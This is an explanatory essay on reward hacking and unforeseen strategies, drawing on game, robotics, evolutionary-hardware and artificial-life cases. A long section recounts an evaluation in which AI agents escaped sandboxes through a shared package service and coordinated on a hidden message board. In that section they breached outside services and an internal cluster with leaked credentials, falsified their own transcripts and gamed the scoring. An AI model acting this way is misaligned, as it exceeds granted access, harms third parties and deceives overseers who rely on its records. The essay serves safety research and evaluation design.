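# How rich an environment must be for unforeseen misaligned strategies to appear

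## What makes a strategy unforeseen and misaligned

An unforeseen misaligned strategy gets an AI system a high score in a way its designers neither wanted nor expected. Researchers have come across such strategies since the 1990s in simulated creatures, game-playing programs and, more recently, language models, mostly by accident during experiments about something else. Finding them on purpose, before a system goes into use, requires an environment in which they can occur. How rich that environment must be is an open question, and the answer depends on what counts as unforeseen and what counts as misaligned.

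Many of the best-known cases come from reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, called the reward, that rates what it did. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for moving a mug towards the sink and loses some for breaking it. The environment is everything that the agent's actions can affect and that can affect its reward. Here it includes the mug, the sink, and any fault in the simulator that nobody has noticed.

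Reward is almost always a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what the designer wants. A designer who wants a tidy house might reward a robot for reducing visible clutter, because a program can count the objects in view but nobody can write down tidiness as a number. Dharna and colleagues point out that the robot may then earn its reward by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a flaw in the score or the environment, without doing the intended task. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), a study of language models, uses a stricter test. It defines hacking as any behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the "true" reward, meaning the function that the researchers would be happy to optimize. This test works in experiments where someone can compute the true reward. Elsewhere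 there is usually no such function, which is why the designer used a proxy.

### CoastRunners

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

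The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit the targets just as they came back. Along the way it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its score averaged 20 percent higher than human players' scores, and was higher than a boat can get by completing the course normally.

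It is tempting to put all of this down to a bad scoring rule. A little arithmetic suggests otherwise. Suppose, to keep things simple, that every target is worth the same, that a boat racing normally hits $N$ targets in the $T$ seconds it takes to finish, and that one lap of the lagoon takes $c$ seconds and hits three. Circling then earns points faster than racing whenever

$$\frac{3}{c} > \frac{N}{T}.$$

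The value of a target cancels out, so the best policy depends on geometry and timing: how many targets stand along the course, how close together the three in the lagoon are, whether a boat has room to turn between them, and how soon they reappear, since a boat that comes round too early hits nothing. The same number of points per target can therefore make racing the best policy on one map and circling the best on another.

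Dharna and colleagues judge that the agent would likely not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the track had had no lagoon. They did not test this by training a second agent on an altered track, but the arithmetic supports their judgement. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point by defining a task's specification to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward.

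A fault in the score can often also be described as a fault in the environment. For example, OpenAI could have repaired CoastRunners by giving points for progress or by moving three targets. Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacks into those that exploit a flawed score and those that exploit a loosely constrained environment, but they call the boundary fuzzy. They say one StarCraft case would have gone into the other category if the researchers had chosen a different repair.

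### Four conditions

Four conditions had to hold before the boat could circle. Circling had to be possible on that map. It had to score higher than the behaviour the designers wanted. The agent had to find it through trial and error during training. And the designers must not have foreseen it, or they would have moved the targets first.

In symbols, let $B$ be the set of behaviours possible in the environment, $R$ the part of $B$ that the agent's search reaches, and $L$ the list of behaviours that the designers expected before the run. Let $S(b)$ be the score of a behaviour $b$, and $V(b)$ how highly the designers would rate it if they saw it. With $b^*$ for the intended behaviour, an unforeseen misaligned strategy is any $b$ for which

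$$b \in R \subseteq B, \qquad S(b) > S(b^*), \qquad V(b) < V(b^*), \qquad b \notin L.$$

(Sometimes the search never gets as far as $b^*$. Then a trick need only outscore whatever intended behaviour the agent has managed to learn.)

A richer environment makes $B$ larger, but this doesn't guarantee an unforeseen misaligned strategy, because the added behaviours may score badly or the search may never reach them. The agent's ability matters just as much. Krakovna and colleagues note that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and stays closer to what the designer meant. An environment can therefore look safe for years until someone puts a better agent into it. What the agent perceives also matters. In one case in *AI Finds A Way*, an agent rewarded for novelty stood watching animated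 flowers, which it could do only because its input was raw pixels.

One of the remedies that OpenAI proposed for CoastRunners, having the agent learn by imitating people, changes how the agent searches for a strategy but leaves the game unchanged. An agent trained this way would finish the race, because the vast majority of people try to. Circling in the lagoon would still score higher than racing, so an agent trained in some other way could find that strategy again.

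The list $L$ is the awkward part, because designers cannot always work out everything their own program allows. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) cites the well-known result in computer science that for many programs nobody can predict the outcome without running them. The paper defines surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and describes it as part of the experimenter's subjective experience. "Unforeseen" is therefore relative to particular people at a particular date. Anyone who sets up a boat race for an agent today knows to look for circling. Hindsight makes it harder to judge what was unforeseen, because people overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they have seen it. A claim that nobody foresaw a strategy is easy to check if the designers wrote down their expectations before the run, but otherwise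 it rests on their memory.

### Move 37

A strategy can be surprising without being misaligned. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program DeepMind built to play the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, its 37th move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn from a young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line, and some thought the operator had made a mistake. Google DeepMind puts the chance of the move being used at 1 in 10,000. Marc Lanctot, a researcher who watched from the company's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that the coworker narrating the match paused when he saw the move, and that people in the room were unsure for the next hour or two how the game would go.

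The rules of Go allowed Move 37 and AlphaGo's search found it, but nobody had anticipated it. The move was not misaligned, because AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which is what its designers wanted. Go players have since adopted ideas from AlphaGo and play better as a result. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) looks back on the move as a sign that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems. A designer who prevented every unforeseen strategy would also lose discoveries like this one.

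Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions. At the other end is a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. They concede that there is no objective way to distinguish between the two types of solution. Some cases fall in between, such as a fusion-reactor controller that held the plasma stable, as its task required, but used the magnetic coils in a way that strained the machine.

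Measuring novelty is not enough to detect misaligned strategies. The difference between the flipped block and Move 37 lies entirely in $V$, what the designers wanted, and measurements of the environment and the agent's behaviour don't capture that. They can at best show that something new has happened, so someone still has to decide whether it is welcome.

### One surprise, or a steady supply

Even a simple environment can produce one unforeseen strategy. CoastRunners is a small game with a simple scoring rule, and one lagoon was enough. Getting a tenth or a hundredth from the same environment is harder. When researchers find a strategy, they add it to $L$ and usually patch the environment so that the strategy drops out of $B$. If the environment and the agent otherwise stay the same, fewer unforeseen strategies remain. New ones appear only if something changes, for example if the world grows,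 other agents adapt, or the search improves. The conditions for getting one unforeseen strategy should therefore be considered separately from the conditions for continuing to get them.

If the stock of loopholes is fixed, a thorough audit before release may be enough. But in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue that no single audit is enough for a system that keeps producing new behaviour. They define the risk of a future output as its expected harm given what an observer knows at time $t$, and they say that certification fails when one output stays under an acceptable threshold $\epsilon$ and a later one exceeds it. They don't establish how common such failures are. Their real examples, including an email agent that lost a safety instruction and began deleting its user's inbox, come from systems they place only partway towards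 endless novelty.

Artificial life, the study of lifelike processes such as evolution in software, robots and chemistry, has tried for longer than any other field to produce continual surprises. Christopher Langton, an American computer scientist, named it in 1986. Its digital worlds typically contain programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for memory and processor time. Lehman and colleagues explain that the researcher doesn't need to score these programs, because some last long enough to reproduce and others disappear. Reproduction takes the place of $S$ in the conditions above. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe the field's long-standing aim as finding the principles behind artificial systems that innovate continually. They add that the incentive in these systems is more like a hypothesis than an instruction.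 The experimenter rewards survival and hopes that it leads to something interesting, perhaps even intelligence, so the results are harder to control than those of a search with a direct target. Artificial life researchers wanted unending novelty, but their worlds mostly stopped producing it. Those failures help show which features of an environment are not enough to sustain novelty.

### What the recorded cases can prove

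Much of what researchers know about unforeseen strategies comes from two collections of stories. Lehman and colleagues compiled the first by requesting anecdotes from the mailing lists of digital evolution, the branch of computing that breeds programs and designs by copying, mutation and selection. They chose from 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, representing the work of more than 50 researchers, in a paper that circulated in 2018 and appeared in a journal in 2020. The sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (August 2026), covers machine learning as a whole and has 26 accounts. Ten come from papers, interviews and posts that were already public, and 16 are newly documented, although for a few of these the experiment was known and only some details are new. The collections are not independent, since Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped lead both.

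Stories like these are good evidence that a behavior is possible, since one documented case is enough to show that it can happen. First-hand accounts often also explain how it happened. Similar cases can also show that a behavior isn't specific to one algorithm. For example, evolution and reinforcement learning have both produced walking robots that move without using their feet.

The stories don't show how often such surprises happen, because nobody sent in the runs where the agent did what it was meant to do. Dharna and colleagues asked for cases where AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and wrote to researchers who had told them such a story before. There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Lehman and colleagues observe that papers report the final successful experiment as if it were the only one, so a great many surprises are fixed as bugs and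 never reported. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The 26 cases that Dharna and colleagues collected therefore do not establish their claim that creativity and mischief are "the rule and not the exception", though it may well be true.

Accounts of the same example also differ in their details. OpenAI describes the points in CoastRunners as the game's own score, while Krakovna and colleagues describe them as a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate steps, given to the agent for hitting blocks along the track. The mistake was trusting the game's score in the first version and adding a badly chosen reward to it in the second.

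Researchers have measured proper rates for some kinds of reward hacking. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* takes all the held-out test examples in which a hack is possible and measures how often the model hacks. Researchers must already know the hack to pick out those examples. The method has no obvious counterpart for unforeseen strategies, because nobody can count the opportunities for them. Researchers could instead write down the behaviours they expect, train many agents, and record how many do something else. Lehman and colleagues suggested a more modest step, a survey of how often practitioners are surprised, which would still depend on self-report. Without a count of some kind, the collections cannot show whether rich environments produce more unforeseen strategies than poor ones, because they leave out environments in which nothing odd happened.

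## Features of the environment that designers did not list

A well-documented case can still show which feature of the environment a strategy relied on, which helps us judge whether the strategy could have appeared in a simpler environment. Often it could not have, even though the feature was small and had little to do with the task.

The basic mechanism is that the rules designers have in mind differ from the rules their program enforces. People who play a game or take on a job fill in the missing rules from common sense, physical intuition or familiarity with the task. Dharna and colleagues point out that only the implemented rules constrain an AI agent.

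In the notation of the four conditions, $B$ is the set of behaviours possible in the environment. Let $I$ be the set that the designers believe to be possible. The gap between them is

$$G = B \setminus I,$$

which contains everything that the program permits and the designers think they have ruled out, or never thought of. Every member of $G$ is a possible strategy, subject to the other conditions. The mismatch can also run the other way. $I \setminus B$ contains behaviours that the designers wrongly believe to be possible, such as solving a task that has no solution. Some misaligned strategies lie outside the gap altogether, because the designers know the rule that the agent uses but have not worked out what it does to the score.

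### Shields and an open border

StarCraft II is a commercial strategy game in which players build armies and fight with them. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) uses its engine to create a benchmark for cooperation. The benchmark consists of 14 small battles in which a separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, while the game's built-in script controls the enemy. The aim is to win, but the default reward also includes points for damage dealt and units killed, to guide learning.

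Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that an attacker must strip away before damaging their health. The shields grow back if nobody hits the unit for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this by repeatedly letting a Protoss unit's shields recover and shooting them down again when they could have killed the unit.

Some figures from later papers show why this could pay. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) lists a Stalker, one of the Protoss units, as having 80 hit points and 80 shield points. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reward as one point for each point of damage, 10 for a kill and 200 for winning the battle. If shield damage counts too, as it did in the experiments that Samvelyan describes, killing a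 Stalker outright earns $80 + 80 + 10 = 170$ points. Letting its shields refill $k$ times first earns

$$170 + 80k.$$

Three refills earn the agents more reward than victory, and they can still collect the victory bonus if they win before time runs out. The early experiments may have used other reward values. However, the agents' learning algorithm discounts rewards by one percent for each step of delay. Delaying victory is most attractive when shields recover quickly or when the team is too weak to count on winning.

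Samvelyan and colleagues mention in their description of the benchmark that shields regenerate, but not what this implies for a reward based on damage. Enemies that never recover would have excluded the strategy, and *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lighter version of the benchmark, notes that some unit types do not regain health once hit. Eight of the 14 published battles have no Protoss enemies, and so no enemy shields, but one of the eight includes an enemy Medivac, which heals other units and could in principle allow the same cycle of damage and repair. Removing shields would not have been enough to exclude the strategy there, because it can use any damage that the enemy can undo.

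Rewarding only the result would also stop the farming. The benchmark has an option that gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so a refilled shield adds no reward. But the other StarCraft case arose in experiments without the extra rewards. Jakob Foerster, a co-author of the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that the rewards were going up and the team thought training was going as planned until they looked at what the agents were doing. The agents had learned to run out of the area where the simulator let them control their units. Control then passed to the game's own AI, which Foerster calls "pretty competent", and it fought the battle for them.

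The score matched the researchers' goal this time, since they did want the team to win. The benchmark's main measure, the percentage of battles won, would also have looked good. But they had not specified who should do the fighting. They had considered a related problem, because in StarCraft II an idle unit that comes under attack shoots back without orders. Samvelyan and colleagues switched this off in the published benchmark by giving the agents modified copies of the units. The border gave the agents the same kind of help in a different way, and the researchers prevented this by changing what happens there.

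The strategy needed a border that units could cross and a second program that could take over. A simulator written only for these skirmishes would probably not have included such a program. The researchers were using a small part of a complete commercial game, and the rest of the game, including that program, was still present.

Shield farming and the border strategy are weak evidence that patching one exploit leads to another, because it is unclear which came first. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents turned to the border after the researchers had stopped them from farming shields. Foerster, however, places the border strategy in "the first experiments" without the extra rewards, which could have come before or after the shield problem.

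### A missing rule and a faulty copy

Designers can also create an opportunity by removing something. In the humanoid walker, a standard test in simulated robotics, a roughly human-shaped figure has to move forward as fast as possible. Normally the trial ends when the figure's torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without this rule, if the figure walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed on the ground, the penalties for thrashing would count against its earlier good steps.

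Sumeet Batra and colleagues wanted to find many different gaits, not just the fastest one. Their algorithm sorted gaits by the proportion of time that each foot spent on the ground. They assumed that a walker could not score zero, which would mean that a foot never touched the ground. They told Dharna and colleagues that they removed the height limit to see what would happen. The walker fell over immediately and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, and both feet scored close to zero.

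Removing the height limit simplified the rules and made this strategy possible. The hips and the ground were already there, and only the limit had kept the figure from using them in this way. Features add behaviours to $B$ and constraints remove them, so an environment with almost no rules can still be rich.

It is less clear that the gait was misaligned. Batra and colleagues had asked the algorithm for gaits with every possible amount of foot contact, including none. The gait it found with no foot contact surprised them, but it did not conflict with what they wanted. Someone who wanted a robot that walks upright would consider it misaligned.

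David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) created a more troublesome kind of gap when they replaced the shooting game Doom with an imitation. They trained one neural network to compress each frame of the game into a short code and another to predict what would happen next. Together the networks formed a world model, a learned simulator in which a small controller could practise without the computation needed to run the game.

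The controller scored well in the learned simulator of Doom, in some runs by moving so that the monsters never fired a fireball. When a fireball began to form, the controller's movements could make it disappear, although Doom has no such rule. The simulator's predictions were wrong in situations unlike those in its training data, and the controller had learned to create those situations. The controller also had access to the simulator's internal memory, which no player of the real game can see, and this made the errors easier to exploit.

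The strategy depended on prediction error in the imitation of the game. The original game is more intricate but would have excluded the strategy, so a simplified environment is not automatically safer. A simplification that approximates the original can introduce loopholes that the original does not have. Researchers can test for these by running the policy in the real game to see whether it still works. The StarCraft researchers could not run such a test because they had no more authentic version of their benchmark.

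### Flowers, water and passers-by

The feature that trapped Peter Whidden's agent was scenery. Whidden was training it to play *Pokémon Red*, a long adventure game in which a player may take tens of thousands of actions before achieving anything that counts as progress. To encourage exploration, he rewarded the agent for seeing new things. The program kept a collection $A$ of shrunken screen images and compared each new screen $x$ with it. If even the closest stored image was further away than a threshold $\tau$, that is, if

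$$\min_{a \in A} \lVert x - a \rVert > \tau,$$

the agent earned a reward and the program added the screen to the collection.

At first this worked, and the agent soon left the room where the game begins. Outside, it got stuck in a part of the starting town with animated water and flowers and other characters walking about. Whidden told Dharna and colleagues that this combination kept producing new screens, which were much easier to collect than those in the next town.

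A few moving elements can produce thousands of different screens. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the water and the flowers each cycle independently through four images, and that two characters can each stand on any of 20 squares. That gives $4 \times 4 \times 20 \times 20 = 6{,}400$ different screens, all of which an agent could see while standing still. Most differ only slightly, so Whidden was able to fix the problem by raising $\tau$ until the animations no longer counted as new. The agent then went on to explore the rest of the map.

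The agent could not have used this strategy in a town with a still background and nobody in it. The animations don't affect how to win, so a designer who listed everything relevant to the game would have left them out. Giving the agent a description of the scene instead of pixels would have removed this trap, but Dharna and colleagues warn that the agent might then have found another source of novelty in the descriptions.

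Researchers already called the general problem the "noisy TV", because an agent seeking novelty could watch a screen of random noise forever. Whidden's case was a new instance of this known problem, so he could have listed staring at something that keeps changing as an expected behaviour, even without guessing that the agent would stare at flowers.

### A radio from the room next to the circuit

Every feature so far existed in software, so someone could in principle have found it by reading the code. Bird and Layzell (2002) ran their experiment on physical hardware. They wanted an evolutionary algorithm to produce an oscillator, a circuit that turns a power supply into a regular wave. The algorithm could connect transistors in different ways through a grid of switches. The researchers left out capacitors, which usually set the wave's frequency, to force an unusual solution.

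The scoring function rewarded any measurable signal, a frequency close to 25,000 cycles per second, and a steady rhythm. Rewarding any signal, even noise, was meant to give the search somewhere to start. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score although it was not an oscillator. On an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays electrical signals, its output fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Dharna and colleagues describe how the tracks on the circuit board had become an aerial, with which the circuit picked up radio waves from computers in the laboratory and amplified them.

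The short measurement time made it easier for a borrowed signal to pass as the output of an oscillator. Each sample lasted two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at 25,000 cycles per second, so the signal had to remain stable for less time than an engineer would expect of an oscillator. A longer sample might have exposed the borrowed signal, but it would have left the aerial in place.

A simulated circuit would have excluded this strategy, because nobody would have thought to simulate the radio emissions of a nearby computer. A room shielded against radio waves would presumably have excluded it too. Bird and Layzell concluded that evolution in hardware may exploit "any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behavior", anywhere in the surroundings. The environment of a bench experiment therefore includes the bench, the room and whatever is switched on in it. In such a setting, $B$ has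 no source code to consult. Designers can still remove particular features, but they cannot check that a list of features is complete.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI used an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. The surroundings included a company's internal network and the public internet. Each agent, a language model with tools, had to exploit a given weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

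Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the sandboxes were supposed to keep the agents away from the internet and, in most settings, from one another. Many tasks required extra software, so OpenAI let the agents download packages from Artifactory, a software storage service that the company hosted internally.

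*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 of the platform's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

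The figures are approximate. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data is also missing a small share of the communication.

Much of what the designers believed to be out of reach was not:

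- **Other agents.** The sandboxes were separate, but they all used the same copy of Artifactory. METR notes that its makers did not design the service to prevent users from communicating. An agent with permission to install packages could see traces of what others were doing and leave messages for them.
- **The internet.** Artifactory had its own connection, which it needed for fetching packages. The agents found ways to make it pass on other requests.
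- **Outside services.** Once online, agents found login credentials that people had accidentally made public. They used these to get into Hugging Face, and they also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider.
- **OpenAI's own systems.** By 19 July agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.
- **The record of their own actions.** Some agents worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found such falsified entries in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale.

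The agents could also change the transcripts. This matters for every method that relies on reading what an agent did, because an evaluator treats a transcript as an observation of the environment from outside.

Nearly all of this depended on a single convenience, a package service that the sandboxes shared and that could itself reach the internet. Had OpenAI installed the necessary software in advance and left the service out, agents would have had neither this meeting place nor this way out. The company has in effect made that simplification since. OpenAI reports that it removed Artifactory from the research environment and at first blocked every outgoing connection. (How far test environments can be isolated without losing their value is a separate problem.)

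#### Tasks without a solution

Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible, which gave agents a reason to look for a way out. The weakness named in the task did not always allow anyone to take the flag, and the designers had not noticed. These tasks belong to $I \setminus B$ because the solution the designers intended did not exist. An agent could not find the intended behaviour however well it searched, so anything that seemed likely to earn a pass was an improvement.

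The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. According to OpenAI, these 198 made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of them may have been very hard rather than impossible, but the pattern still suggests that agents looked for other approaches mainly when the intended one did not work.

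The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in training. On 8 May an agent needed files from the internet to complete a spreadsheet, but it had no internet access. It tried to get online through Artifactory and failed, but happened to write a file there in the process. Four days later another agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and replied with their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for Artifactory.

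#### An attack that earned nothing

The attack did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's scoring program required only a correct flag, and the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of setting up the board. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, which also mentions a check for whether the agent used the intended weakness to get the flag. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had not implemented.

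If a misaligned strategy is defined as one that scores higher than the intended behaviour, the definition covers submitting the calculated flag on an impossible task but not breaking into Hugging Face, which added nothing to $S$. The agents were acting on a score that they had inferred from public documents, and it differed from the real one. When agents can read about their own evaluation, designers have to consider both the rules and what the agents will conclude about them.

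The two accounts emphasize different motives. OpenAI says that a primary driver was the attempt to look up solutions online, while METR judges that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an effort to understand the scoring program, not to steal answers. Both could be right about different stages, since OpenAI also reports that agents kept going after they had the flag because they expected a check. On either reading, the agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI classifies the behaviour as reward hacking, a term it illustrates with the boat circling its lagoon.

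#### Who had not foreseen it

One of the investigators called the incident "absolutely wild" in the Planned Obsolescence blog post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but an internal team at OpenAI had already noticed both message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and the colleagues on call advised that the run need not be stopped. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the board or did not see its significance.

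The list $L$ of expected behaviours is therefore hard to define for a large organisation. By July, some people's lists included agents communicating through Artifactory, the channel that made the attack possible, but the lists of those who decided whether to resume testing did not. Quite possibly nobody in either group foresaw the scale of the attack.

### What a patch can show

OpenAI had already closed this gap once. Heavy use by the agents brought Artifactory down on 4 July. Over the next two days, the company removed the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the routes agents had used to gain higher privileges, and restricted the requests they could make. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had a new board, where they wrote messages in folder names instead of files.

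The repair closed the old routes to Artifactory's weak points, but it did not change the feature behind them, which was that many agents shared the service and could write to it. The agents had also changed. OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training while the first message board existed. Patching the environment does not remove what a policy has already learned, so a policy that has learned to look for other agents may find them by a different route.

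There is a more general reason to expect something new after a repair. Training tends to settle on the best-scoring strategy that the agent has found. Suppose an environment contains two exploits, $b_1$ and $b_2$, with

$$S(b_1) > S(b_2) > S(b^*).$$

As long as an agent can use one exploit, $b_1$, it may never show any sign of another, $b_2$. If $b_1$ is removed, $b_2$ becomes the most rewarding exploit left to discover. For example, agents had little reason to send messages through folder names, which is awkward, while they could still write files. OpenAI researchers who trained agents to play hide-and-seek also found new exploits after fixing earlier ones.

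Testing after a patch gives some reassurance, but less than one might think. Suppose that a training run has a probability $p$ of producing an exploit, and that $n$ independent runs produce none. The chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with it, set the chance to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Samvelyan and colleagues recommend five runs for each experiment, which is sensible for comparing algorithms. With $n = 5$ the equation gives $p \approx 0.45$, so five clean runs are compatible with an exploit that appears in almost half of all runs. Getting $p$ below 1 percent takes 299 clean runs. Their runs took 8 to 16 hours each, so doing 299 in sequence would take 100 to 200 days for a single battle. Someone would also have to watch what the agents do, because an exploit like the one at the border looks like success in the statistics.

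The same formula gives a less reassuring result when an evaluation starts tens of thousands of agents. If each of 10,000 agents independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap, the chance that at least one finds it is $1 - 0.9999^{10000}$, or about 63 percent. If the agents share a message board, one that finds the gap can tell the others about it.

These calculations also assume that the agent stays the same, but in the game NetHack a new method found an exploit that earlier methods had missed. Dharna and colleagues argue that retraining a model each time someone discovers an exploit cannot reliably protect against undiscovered ones.

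None of these surprises required an especially rich environment. Shields that grow back were enough in one case, a few animated tiles in another, and a missing rule in the case of the humanoid. Such features don't always produce a surprise, since they have surely been present in many experiments that went as planned. But designers cannot rule out a surprise by keeping the environment small. They would have to know how every feature affects the score, which is feasible for a board game with a page of rules but hopeless for a laboratory full of computers.

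## Why most artificial worlds stop producing new behaviour

A forgotten border or a patch of animated flowers can produce one surprise. Artificial life researchers call the capacity to keep producing surprises open-endedness. Tierra and Avida, two well-known worlds whose organisms are computer programs, began with a burst of organisms and behaviours that nobody had designed, but the burst did not last.

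### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra hoping to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, when dozens of major animal groups appeared within a short stretch of the fossil record. He wrote one self-copying program, 80 instructions long, and placed it in the memory of a simulated computer (Ray, 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). The program finds its beginning and end, subtracts to get its length, reserves a free block of memory of that size, and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then runs as a separate organism.

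The organisms take short turns on the processor. The memory holds 60,000 instructions, and when it is about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting organisms, generally the oldest first, although those that make many errors are deleted sooner. Tierra also introduces mutations by flipping random bits. It flips roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions the organisms copy, and flips others throughout the memory at a slower rate. Organisms that copy themselves quickly and avoid errors leave more descendants.

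Ray had written the first organism in Tierra to debug the simulator, and it could do nothing except copy itself. But parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. In one case, a single flipped bit turned the label on an organism's copying routine into the label that marks an organism's end. The organism therefore measured its length as 45 instead of 80, and its offspring lacked the copying routine. They could still reproduce, because organisms in Tierra locate code by searching nearby memory for a matching label, and the search does not stop at an organism's own boundary. An organism cannot overwrite its neighbour's code but can run it, so the parasites copied themselves with the routine of a full-length host.

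Later, some organisms of 79 instructions resisted parasites, until a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could get past the resistance. Hyper-parasites took control of any parasite that ran their code and made it copy them instead of itself. After the hyper-parasites had driven the parasites extinct, 61-instruction organisms evolved that could reproduce only beside others like themselves. Cheaters of 27 instructions then evolved that sat between two such neighbours and captured the processor as control passed from one to the other.

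Ray programmed none of this, though he did expect freely evolving creatures to exploit one another in ways "that we would never think of". He presumably did not foresee the particular forms this took. The parasites were not misaligned, since Ray wanted organisms to surprise him. But he also quotes the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices which evolve their own standards of success would not be useful for our purposes, because their standards might diverge from ours.

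### Longer programs that were no more complex

Ray believed that Tierra showed open-ended evolution. His longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, alternated between long periods of stasis and short bursts of change. Organisms around 80 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another one or two million, organisms about 400 to 800 instructions long took over. Different sizes within that range kept replacing one another, but Ray had not yet seen a community move to a substantially different range, and two communities died out.

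A change in length need not mean a change in behaviour. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, therefore measured how much of each organism's code mattered to what it did. In simplified form, suppose that an organism has $\ell$ instructions, each of which can be any of 32 kinds, and that $\omega$ of the $32^\ell$ possible programs of that length behave in the same way. The organism's complexity, counted in instructions, is

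$$C = \ell - \log_{32} \omega.$$

If 20 of an organism's 80 instructions could be anything without affecting its behaviour, then $\omega = 32^{20}$ and $C = 60$. Adding useless instructions raises $\ell$ and $\log_{32} \omega$ by the same amount, so $C$ stays the same.

Standish decided whether two organisms behaved the same way by pairing each with other organisms and comparing the outcomes. This reduced the organisms from a long run to 26 distinct types. Nobody can check all $32^{80}$ programs of 80 instructions, so he estimated $\omega$ mostly from programs within two mutations of each type. That still took nearly eight years of processor time, spread over many processors.

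In this size-neutral run, Tierra gave organisms processor time in proportion to their length, so long programs were at no disadvantage. Organisms grew from 80 to 526 instructions long within the first 1.4 billion instructions of the 6-billion-instruction run, but their complexity did not increase. The original organism had a complexity of about 70, and none of the other 25 types exceeded it. One type that appeared after 3.3 billion instructions was 397 instructions long but had a complexity of about 34.

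This result comes from one run, which Standish notes was not especially long, and it depends on what counts as the same behaviour. More importantly, new behaviour does not always require more complexity. Ray's first parasite was new because it did without half the code. Complexity still matters because simple organisms can do only a limited number of different things. Standish argues that evolution which stays at low complexity will soon exhaust them, and he says Tierra and Avida produce rich diversity at first and then "peter out".

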